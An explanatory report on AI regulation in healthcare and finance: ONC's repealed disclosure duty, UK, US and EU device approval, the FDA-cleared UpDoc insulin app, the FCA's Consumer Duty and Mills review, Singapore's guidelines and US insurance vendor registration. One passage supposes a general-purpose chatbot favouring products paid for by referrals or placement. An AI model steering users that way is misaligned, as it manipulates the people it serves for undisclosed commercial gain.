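Developers had to provide the information by 31 December 2024, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a medical AI blog, lists 31 items. They included who had developed and funded the tool, its intended uses and the uses it was unsuitable for. The developer also had to describe the training data, explain how it had validated the tool and report how well the tool performed. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description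 from within the software.

A separate provision required developers to manage the risks of these tools. Neither provision set a minimum level of accuracy, so a poor tool could remain in certified software if its developer disclosed the required information. ONC wanted users to have enough information to judge whether a tool was fair, valid and safe. The NHS registry is based on similar reasoning, although an American developer that left out the information risked losing its certification.

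In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would have abolished the disclosure duty, removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 intact, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The final rule still abolished both the disclosure duty and the risk management duty for predictive tools. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so both duties remain in force until then.

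ONC gave several reasons. It found that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it made the proposal.

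In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give healthcare providers more choice. It expects developers to have more time for their customers' particular needs.

HHS estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion. This figure covers all the changes, most of which have nothing to do with AI, and is based on annual savings of about $108 million continuing indefinitely. It is a poor guide to what the disclosure duty cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, was still evaluating the rule when it welcomed several of the changes, and its statement does not mention AI.

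Most public comments on the disclosure duty opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the descriptions were useful mainly to the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software. A committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert cares a great deal about its training data, but a doctor on a night shift has little reason to look it up. Evidence that clinicians ignored the descriptions therefore does not show that hospitals had no use for them.

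The duty had also applied for only about a year when ONC proposed to remove it, which is a short time to demonstrate a clinical benefit, particularly one that depends on hospitals choosing better tools. But its defenders have not shown that it led hospitals to choose better tools.

Critics also doubt that other regulators will fill the gap. Nelson Mullins (2025), a law firm, described the duties as among the few federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard left for those tools, according to Nonalgorithmic. That rule deals with unfair treatment of patients, so it might not cover a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

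Nonalgorithmic compares the change with WISeR, a pilot in six states in which AI companies help decide whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, should approve certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

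The gap of 22 percentage points is not necessarily an error rate, because a system may be designed to leave doubtful cases to a clinician. But the agency could not have learned of the gap from documents the companies submitted before the pilot began, so it had to keep records of the system in use. It did not announce the compliance demands publicly.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and request them again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small practice has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. Small practices are therefore likely to lose the most from the end of a common requirement.

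## Approving software as a medical device before it is sold

Medical device law requires a developer whose software has a medical purpose to show that the software meets legal requirements before selling it. For riskier software, an outside body must agree that it does. This relies less on the buyer than a disclosure rule, which helps only buyers who can interpret what a developer discloses.

A patient whose doctor prescribes an app that adjusts insulin doses cannot test the app's calculations and probably did not choose it. The doctor knows more but may still miss a fault that affects one patient in several thousand. The case for approval before sale is that an expert who examines the product at that stage can protect everyone who later uses it.

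Some harm also cannot be reversed. If tax software gets an expense wrong, the taxpayer can usually correct the return, but a patient who takes too much insulin because of a software error can have a seizure or die within hours. If a regulator waits for complaints, the first patients discover the fault by being harmed, and compensation is a poor remedy for them or their families.

Supporters also argue that the developer should carry the burden of proof, because it knows how it built and tested the product and earns money from selling it. Otherwise the regulator would have to show that a product was dangerous before removing it, often with less information than the developer. In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission's two chairs, both doctors, took a similar view. They wrote that any technology "has to prove its worth" and that the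 system should keep out products that are unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations.

These arguments are stronger for software that directly affects treatment than for software that, for example, books appointments, so the law first has to distinguish between the two.

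### From intended purpose to sale

UK device law starts with the product's intended purpose, meaning the use its developer describes on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. Developers therefore have a good deal of control over whether the law applies to them, but the MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the developer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on its website or in a sales presentation.

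The next step is qualification, which means deciding whether that purpose makes the product a medical device. The legal definition covers software intended for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, among other purposes. Being used in a hospital does not by itself make software a device. Software that only reproduces a textbook is not a device, even if a doctor uses it to help reach a diagnosis. Including a language model neither makes a product a device nor exempts it. The MHRA applied this test to AI scribes in July 2026, and the RCP disputes the results. Developers have to repeat the test whenever they change a product, because a new feature can give it a medical purpose.

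A product that qualifies then goes into one of four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb or III. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is normally in Class IIa. The MHRA interprets this to include software that provides a diagnosis, supplies decisive information for one, or comes with claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. A program that estimates the probability of a disease would probably count if its developer intends clinicians to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. For products aimed at the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. Software is in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs, such as heart function or breathing, and a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Software that no other rule covers is in Class I.

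The class determines who examines the evidence. *Medical devices*, the government's guidance on conformity assessment, sets out the options:

| Class | Who decides that the device conforms | What an approved body examines |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | The developer | Nothing, unless the device is sterile or has a measuring function |
| **IIa** | The developer, with an approved body's certificate | One of four things: the products themselves, production quality, final inspection and testing, or the full quality system |
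| **IIb** | The developer, with an approved body's certificate | The full quality system, or a type examination plus one of the narrower checks |
| **III** | The developer, with an approved body's certificate | The full quality system and the design dossier, or a type examination plus one of the narrower checks |

A type examination is a check of a representative example of the product. Two of the options for Class IIa concern manufacturing, which matters less for software because every copy is the same, so a software developer is more likely to choose an audit of its full quality system. This audit covers how the developer designs, tests and controls its products. A certificate from it is good evidence that the developer works carefully, but the auditor may not have run the software and counted its mistakes.

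The developer has to supply evidence for every class of device, and some devices need a clinical investigation. Most developers also follow international standards for quality and risk management, though these are optional. Once the developer has any certificate it needs, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the UKCA mark and registers the device with the MHRA. The approved body, not the MHRA, decides whether to issue a certificate, so the MHRA may know little about the product at this stage.

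After the sale, the developer must monitor the device and report serious incidents. These duties matter particularly for AI, because testing before release covers only some of the accents, illnesses and phrasings that occur in use.

### Devices that nobody outside the company has examined

Ordinary Class I software needs only the developer's own declaration and registration with the MHRA, as the government explains in *Medical devices: how to comply with the legal requirements*. Great Britain also accepts Class I devices that developers have self-certified under EU rules, according to the *Guidance on Class I medical devices*.

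Software can therefore be a medical device without having been independently examined. Self-certification under device law still carries more weight than following HMRC's AI guidance, because the developer makes a declaration under binding law and must have evidence to support it.

HTN reports that the national commission noted that developers declare many AI-enabled devices and programs to be Class I. The patients whom prior approval is supposed to protect are unlikely to know an app's class.

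The MHRA published draft regulations in May 2026 that would change the classification rules but generally leave medical software in Class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The firm contrasts this with current EU law, which generally puts such software in Class IIa. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, so a developer could need an outside certificate to sell a program in Belfast but only its own declaration to sell it in London.

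The draft regulations would also prohibit misleading or unsupported claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance, including in sales material. They would let developers use authorisations from the United States, Canada or Australia to help them enter the British market. Latham & Watkins expected Parliament to approve the regulations in December 2026, with most of them taking effect in June 2027 and the route for foreign authorisations in 2028.

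### The American routes to market

In the United States, the FDA normally makes the decision itself. Its three main routes require quite different kinds of evidence.

Under the first route, known as 510(k) after a section of the governing law, the company chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that its own product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective or raise different questions about its safety. The company often does not need a clinical trial. The FDA "clears" a device by this route, whereas "approval" strictly refers to the most demanding route.

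De Novo classification is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate. The FDA decides what controls the new category needs, and other companies can later use the device as a predicate. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices. The company has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and a comparison with an older product is not enough.

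The 510(k) route saves companies from proving again what regulators already accept, but the result depends heavily on which predicate device they choose and how they describe the differences from it. Adding a language model could be a small difference if it only replaces a keypad, or a very large one if its output determines a patient's treatment.

### Decision support outside FDA review

Some clinical software does not have to use any of these routes. Congress excluded certain decision-support tools from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

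- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

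Whether software meets the first criterion can depend on how often someone takes a measurement. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device.

Under the third criterion, software can offer a list of options but should not issue a specific directive. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and another that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems. If the second tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would stay under FDA oversight, because a doctor would have little time to question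 the result.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data and methods they used and how they validated the software. Much of this overlaps with the information that ONC will stop requiring on 28 December. Providing it still helps developers keep their products outside device law, but the FDA does not review the explanation before sale. A language model probably cannot fully meet the criterion, since even its developer usually cannot explain exactly how it reached an answer.

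The exclusion assumes that professionals actually review recommendations, but the FDA warns of automation bias, which it says gets worse in urgent situations.

How regulators treat tools that draft clinical documents is less certain. In one FDA example, software drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings and includes a specific diagnostic recommendation for a professional to review. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software unless, for instance, it analyses the image itself. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) interprets this as openness to generative AI in documentation, but finds it still unclear how the FDA views the full range of documentation tools. Britain is stricter on this point, since the MHRA treats an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses as a device.

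The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients or their carers, because no health professional reviews its recommendations. A company that wants a language model to talk to patients about their treatment will therefore usually have to deal with the FDA.

### UpDoc and the first patient-facing language model

On 25 June 2026 UpDoc (2026), a Californian start-up, announced that the FDA had cleared its medical device software, which uses patient-facing large language models. The law firm McGuireWoods points out that the description of it as the first such software is the company's own.

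The FDA had cleared UpDoc's insulin app six months earlier, on 23 December 2025. *The Weekly Inference*, published by another law firm, Steptoe, treats this as the clearance the announcement referred to. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, was more cautious in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) because it could not rule out a newer decision that the FDA had yet to publish.

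The product works in four steps:

1. A health professional sets the patient's treatment plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them, the target glucose range and what to do about particular symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking to the app.
3. A separate part of the software applies the professional's rules to this information and calculates the next dose.
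4. The app gives the patient the new instructions. Depending on the plan, it may instead tell them to eat something sweet, contact their doctor or seek urgent care.

The language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same readings under the same plan should always produce the same dose. Nobody could safely assume this if a language model calculated it.

The company's summary, published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), describes further limits. By default, the app can change a dose by no more than 20% at a time, though the professional can set a different limit. It can raise the dose only every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a review by the professional. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

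The clearance also limits UpDoc to prescription use by adults with type 2 diabetes, and patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The predicate, the existing device with which UpDoc was compared, was d-Nav, which also calculates insulin doses from a professional's instructions. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that the two products have the same intended use and users. The FDA classified UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, a category it regulates under a rule written for lung function calculators.

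The two FDA documents refer to a "Conversation Service" or "UpDoc Agent" and do not mention a language model. The company presents voice and chat as ways of entering data. Innolitics believes this limited role is probably why UpDoc could use the 510(k) route and did not need a De Novo classification.

The evidence was correspondingly limited. UpDoc tested the software and its cybersecurity, and studied whether patients and professionals could use it safely. The FDA expected documentation suitable for software of "major" concern, because a wrong dose could seriously harm a patient. But UpDoc did no clinical testing for the application. Stanford researchers had run a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant, but they completed it in 2022, before UpDoc publicly described its use of language models.

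This is reasonable evidence that the dose calculator works as its designers intended. It is weaker evidence about the new part of the product, the model that records what patients say. A fixed algorithm will not invent a dose, but it can calculate the wrong dose from the wrong information. If a patient says, "I was 180 last night, but 95 this morning," and the model records 180 as the morning reading, the algorithm may raise a dose that it should have left unchanged. If she mentions in passing that she felt shaky and the model fails to record it as a symptom, it would not trigger the app's lock. The limits on each dose change make a single mistake less dangerous, but they would not prevent it.

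The FDA may have examined such errors, since its reviewers found evidence of "comprehensive testing across anticipated use scenarios". The published documents do not name the model or give a rate for misheard numbers or missed symptoms. By contrast, the FDA requires data that UpDoc later imports from other sources to match manually entered values exactly.

UpDoc also provides some evidence of how prior approval influences design. Innolitics advises other companies to choose one narrow function, turn free conversation into structured data and keep the model away from final clinical decisions unless they can validate that role. Innolitics has a commercial interest in getting products cleared, so its advice is a fairly good guide to what developers think the FDA will accept. It is harder to say whether UpDoc would have built a different product if it hadn't needed FDA clearance, because a company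 might use a fixed algorithm for insulin anyway to protect its patients and avoid lawsuits.

### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts with intended purpose and sorts devices into four classes. Independent organisations called notified bodies do the work that approved bodies do in Britain. The main difference for software is that less of it is in Class I, so more developers need an outside assessment. That may change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some medical software down to Class I.

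The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It generally treats AI as high-risk when it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. The developer must then meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Self-certified devices are mostly exempt from these duties, so moving software down to Class I could remove the need for outside assessment under both laws.

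The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. By May 2026 the European Parliament and Council had agreed to give developers until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year longer than the original Act allowed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Until then, device law protects a hospital that buys an AI device, but the hospital cannot assume that the developer meets the AI Act's requirements.

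### Time, cost and the advantage of large companies

Approval can be fairly quick once a company has applied. The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and decided 85 days later, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Glytec, another insulin software company, waited 159 days for clearance in the same category, according to the 510k Database. Two cases are too few to establish a typical time, and these figures exclude the months or years a company spends on design, testing and paperwork before it applies.

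In Europe, developers have complained of inconsistent costs and unclear timetables. New EU rules will govern how notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, quote for their work and how long they take, but only for contracts signed on or after 25 February 2027. Morgan Lewis reports that notified bodies worry that they may not have the resources to comply, which would limit how much the deadlines help developers.

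In Britain, the direct costs include an annual registration fee, which took effect on 1 April 2026 and funds the MHRA's monitoring of devices in use. The minister presenting the fee to a parliamentary committee argued that it would spread these costs more fairly across the industry (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 21st January 2026*, 2026). Developers of Class I devices do not pay an approved body, which makes self-certification attractive to small companies.

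Critics object that prior approval favours large companies, which spread the fixed costs over more sales, employ regulatory specialists and can afford to wait for a decision. The draft British regulations would add to the paperwork by requiring developers to keep technical documents for at least ten years beyond the lifetime of a device. LexBlog's *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (2026) reports that the MHRA has asked whether its documentation requirements would be proportionate for small companies and software.

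UpDoc shows that a young company can get a device cleared in the US. But it had raised $18 million by the time it announced the clearance, employed its own head of regulatory affairs and hired a consultancy to handle the application. It also had a convenient predicate, an earlier device to compare its own with. A small company with a more original product might have no predicate and need a De Novo classification, which would mean gathering more evidence. If it succeeded, its competitors could then use its device as their predicate, at lower cost.

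Comparison with existing devices may therefore help small companies copy more than it helps them innovate. Copying is sometimes good in medicine, because regulators and doctors already understand the risks of the older product. It is less helpful if a new product would have been safer than anything on the market.

Regulators can reduce the burden by letting more developers certify themselves, but this removes the outside examination that justifies prior approval. According to HTN, the national commission proposed staged routes to market so that developers could gather evidence from real use. A small company could then earn some income before it had completed its evidence. The first patients would use a product whose safety was less certain, so they would need closer monitoring than later patients.

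## Holding the regulated firm responsible for outcomes

Under financial conduct rules, a bank is as responsible for a third-party chatbot misleading a customer as it would be for a mistake by its own staff. The bank does not need the FCA to approve the chatbot before buying it, and the company that built it may have no obligations to the FCA.

The FCA considers an approach "focused on outcomes" best for a fast-moving technology. The same duty applies whichever tool a firm uses, so the FCA does not have to define AI or rewrite the rule whenever models change. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most advanced of their time, between the start of his review in late 2025 and its publication on 6 July 2026.

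Rules aimed at generative AI would also miss older systems that can do as much harm, such as a model that helps decide who gets a loan. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 75% of financial firms used AI, but foundation models made up only 17% of the uses, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. That share has probably risen since.

The firm also knows its customers better than the developer does. A bank can see whether a customer missed a payment after talking to the chatbot, while the developer may see only the conversation. The bank may know that a customer is recently bereaved or struggling with debt, and can pass her to a member of staff. It also decides whether to use the chatbot.

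Customers benefit from having one company to complain to, because they do not have to work out whether the foundation model, the developer's instructions or the bank's out-of-date documents caused the mistake. Compensation can also repair most financial losses, so it is more reasonable to rely on evidence gathered once the software is in use than it would be for an insulin app. This argument is weaker when a customer loses her home or learns during an illness that she has no insurance.

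### The duties on the firm

The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty also sets outcomes in four areas. Products and services should meet customers' needs, and their price should be fair value. Customers should receive information that lets them make informed decisions, and enough support to use what they have bought.

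A bank could meet some of these requirements and still fail others. Its chatbot might give accurate answers but offer no way to reach a person, which would be a failure of support. Its pricing model might charge a loyal customer more because it predicts she will not switch, which raises a question of fair value.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for how a firm runs each area of its business. The FCA approves them, and a formal statement sets out their responsibilities. They must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas. A senior manager at a bank who never asked how it had tested its chatbot would struggle to show that she had taken such steps, even if another company built the chatbot. Mills argues that personal accountability could discourage firms from putting growth above everything else and treating fines as a routine expense.

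Operational resilience rules require firms to identify the services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm, and to decide how long each could be unavailable before that harm occurs. For instance, if customers mainly use a chatbot to report stolen cards, the bank needs another way to take reports when the model supplier has an outage. These rules offer less protection against a chatbot that stays online and gives wrong answers.

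Firms also keep their regulatory obligations when they outsource work. Banks have to consider the supervisory statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees their financial soundness. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes that all these rules already apply to AI, but notes that regulators accept that firms need more clarity on how they apply, particularly to generative models.

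### From a wrong answer to redress

Suppose a customer with a £200,000 mortgage asks her bank's chatbot how much she can repay early without a charge. Her deal allows 10% a year, but the chatbot's answer is 20%. She repays £40,000, and the bank charges her 3% of the £20,000 above the real limit, or £600.

The chatbot has prevented her from making a properly informed decision. The bank would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, since language models are well known for inventing plausible answers. But the Duty requires the bank to do what a prudent firm could reasonably do, so a single wrong answer does not prove a breach. Much would depend on whether the bank had tested the chatbot on its own mortgage terms and kept checking its answers after launch.

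The customer first complains to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to respond. If the bank refuses to refund the £600, she can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. An ombudsman can order the bank to pay her, and the decision binds the bank if she accepts it. This route matters because customers have no right to sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty.

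The chatbot may have told hundreds of other customers the same thing. If the bank finds that it has caused these customers foreseeable harm, the Duty requires it to act in good faith to put this right, including by paying redress where appropriate, and it should not wait for each customer to complain. The FCA does not settle individual complaints, but it could press the bank to withdraw the chatbot and review past conversations. In a serious case it could fine the bank. It could also take action against the senior manager responsible, but would have to show that she had not taken reasonable steps. A record of her decision to keep the chatbot running after repeated complaints would be strong evidence.

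The bank may then try to recover its costs from the developer, if their contract allows it. It may also have struggled to assess the product. The FCA engaged with around 140 firms during 2025 and reported that they found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' AI fitted their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

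In this example the customer can see the charge on her statement. If the chatbot had wrongly told her that her insurance did not cover a loss, she might never have claimed or learned of the mistake. The bank would then have to find the error itself by checking the chatbot's answers.

### What Mills found sound and what he found under strain

Mills concludes that the framework remains sound and does not need replacing, after considering how the human role changes as AI does more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. When AI acts as a consultant, it makes a recommendation and the human decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors a system that acts within set limits.

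Existing rules come under strain at different points on this scale:

| Rules | First sign of strain | Problem with the most autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Operational resilience** | Operator | One failure could spread quickly across firms and markets |
| **Regulatory perimeter** (which activities need FCA authorisation) | Collaborator | AI platforms could become the main gateway to financial services without being regulated |
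| **Boundary between advice and guidance** | Consultant | AI could manage people's finances outside the rules on advice |
| **Senior Managers Regime** | Approver | Managers may struggle to show that they had meaningful control |
| **Consumer Duty** | Approver | Firms may struggle to show that customers understood and consented |

Mills expects the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to work well for the drafting tools that advisers use. A customer service chatbot is harder to place on the scale, because the customer still makes the decision but nobody at the bank reads the chatbot's answers before the customer sees them.

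Even when AI is only a tool, it strains operational resilience because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Each bank can make its own backup plan, but it cannot see how many competitors would need another supplier on the same day. Firms that use similar models might also make similar decisions and all stop serving the same group of customers. Mills therefore recommends that regulators map shared dependencies and test how systems behave together, as well as supervising each firm.

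The Consumer Duty becomes harder to apply when a system makes thousands of small decisions over time. A customer might agree once to let an AI agent, a system that can act on her behalf, move her savings between accounts. Months later, the firm will find it difficult to show that she still understands what the agent is doing, and she may lose money before she notices a problem.

Mills expects senior managers' accountability to remain formally clear but become harder to exercise. He thinks better testing tools and more interpretable future models could help. Firms told him they wanted clearer guidance on which steps would count as reasonable.

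Mills had substantial evidence, including 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. But he was an FCA executive director who had helped build the Consumer Duty, so his conclusion that it works is not entirely independent. He also relies partly on the views of firms, none of which argued for changing the accountability model. Their support shows that they find the rules acceptable, but it does not establish that customers are well protected.

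### Chatbots that no financial firm provides

If the mortgage customer had asked ChatGPT instead, she would probably have had no regulated firm to complain to about the answer. The FCA regulates particular activities, such as giving investment advice in the course of business, whatever technology a company uses. A general-purpose chatbot may influence someone's decision without clearly carrying out any of these activities.

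About 26% of the consumers surveyed for Mills trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Many did not realise they might have little or no formal recourse if something went wrong. General consumer law may help, but Mills notes that its effectiveness depends on the circumstances.

These tools could also help people who go without advice, since only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. Regulated firms complain that they cannot compete on equal terms. Under rules for "targeted support", they can make recommendations to groups of customers with shared characteristics, but a general-purpose chatbot can respond to everything a person tells it about her own finances. If an AI company starts to earn money from referrals or paid placement, its chatbot could also favour certain products, much as a salesperson on commission might.

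Mills recommends that the FCA review the scale, nature and effects of general-purpose language models outside its perimeter. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and examine how the existing legal tests apply to conversations with a chatbot. The FCA could then revise its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or change nothing. Mills wants the review finished within three to six months of his report, by 6 January 2027 at the latest.

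Mills suggests that the FCA monitor harm, talk to the AI companies and prepare measures that it could introduce gradually. One is the Designated Activities Regime, through which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring the company to become an authorised firm. He does not propose that every AI company need full authorisation, but in the longer term he recommends seeking more direct powers for the FCA under this regime and under digital markets and consumer law.

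The FCA has begun to address technology companies more directly. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November 2026, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), and reminded regulated firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents. These expectations do not bring technology companies within the regulatory perimeter, which only the Treasury can change.

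### The Treasury Committee's criticism and the FCA's reply

Before Mills reported, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in its report of 20 January 2026 that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee had opened its inquiry in February 2025 and received 84 written submissions, along with letters from six major AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

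The Treasury Committee was concerned that customers could not tell how AI reached decisions about them, and that these decisions might exclude disadvantaged people. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) reports that it also warned of increased fraud and unregulated financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT. The Consumer Duty can address the first two concerns when a regulated firm makes the decision. It offers much less protection against advice from an unregulated chatbot or against fraudsters, who will not comply with it.

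The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also wanted to know how well senior managers needed to understand the systems they oversee, and urged the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026).

The FCA answered that its existing rules were flexible enough. For example, the Consumer Duty could lead firms to tell customers when they use AI and to check that the AI does not discriminate against vulnerable people, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. But firms have to infer these steps from a general duty, and two firms may reasonably reach different conclusions about what they must tell customers.

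Regulators themselves have expressed some doubt. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive asked how to preserve trust when technology was moving markets "dramatically faster than the frameworks governing them". Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that regulators must keep asking whether rules that apply to any technology are still sufficient, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Neither called for separate AI rules.

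The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, meeting the committee's deadline for guidance. The document contains examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems with the regulator's support.

The publication covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). These include both sets of rules the committee had asked for help with. The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

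Lawyers disagree about how useful the FCA's publication is. Latham & Watkins recommends that firms compare each AI use with the examples, keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations and prepare for closer supervision. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

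Both may be right. A firm can learn from an example that closely resembles its own system, but a senior manager cannot tell from an example how much testing is enough. If firms follow advice like Latham & Watkins', they may start to treat the examples as a checklist. This would give them more certainty but less of the flexibility that the FCA considers the main advantage of its approach.

### More detailed duties in Singapore

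The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, also holds financial institutions responsible for their AI but gives them more detail about how to manage it. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions, covering oversight, risk management policies, controls over AI from development to retirement, and the staff and skills firms need, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025).

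MAS also named risks specific to generative AI, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads, and leaks of customer data to outside tools. Its deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, described the guidelines as "proportionate" and "risk-based" in Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). In March 2026 MAS followed the proposal with a toolkit that includes a handbook for putting AI risk management into practice, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*.

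MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The tracker lists 7 October 2027 as the start date for the provisions on oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for those on controls and capabilities. MAS had originally proposed a 12-month transition.

A compliance officer in Singapore should therefore have a clearer idea of which policies to write than one in London. Singapore's guidelines carry no penalties of their own, but MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when assessing its risks. The main danger is that a firm can have every policy in place and still run a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. The Consumer Duty is stronger here because it requires firms to look at what happened to customers.

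### American insurance regulators and the vendors behind insurers

US state insurance regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), are considering whether to deal with software suppliers directly. In December 2025, NAIC (2025) first proposed requiring companies that supply data and models to insurers to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products. The proposal covered any insurance function that directly affected consumers.

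Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* reports that by March 2026 the working group responsible was considering a narrower duty to register. The July draft, NAIC (2026), applies to pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) for property and casualty insurance, such as home and motor cover. Under the draft, a vendor should give regulators its documentation, test results and records of model changes on request. Regulators could also ask for the results of any bias tests.

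The registry would also show regulators which insurers had bought each product. If one insurer found that a model was overcharging a group of customers, the regulator could quickly identify the others that might have the same problem. The NHS registry and HMRC's lists of recognised software do not publish who has bought each product, and a British financial regulator that supervises firms one at a time may not know either. Mills makes a similar point about regulators' limited view of which firms share the same models.

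The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade body, objects that the framework does not clearly identify the regulatory gap it is meant to fill. In its comments, ACLI recommends voluntary registration, limited to vendors whose AI models directly affect consumers through pricing, underwriting or claims. ACLI would exclude data suppliers. It adds that insurers would still have to examine the models themselves, so registration could add work without replacing those reviews.

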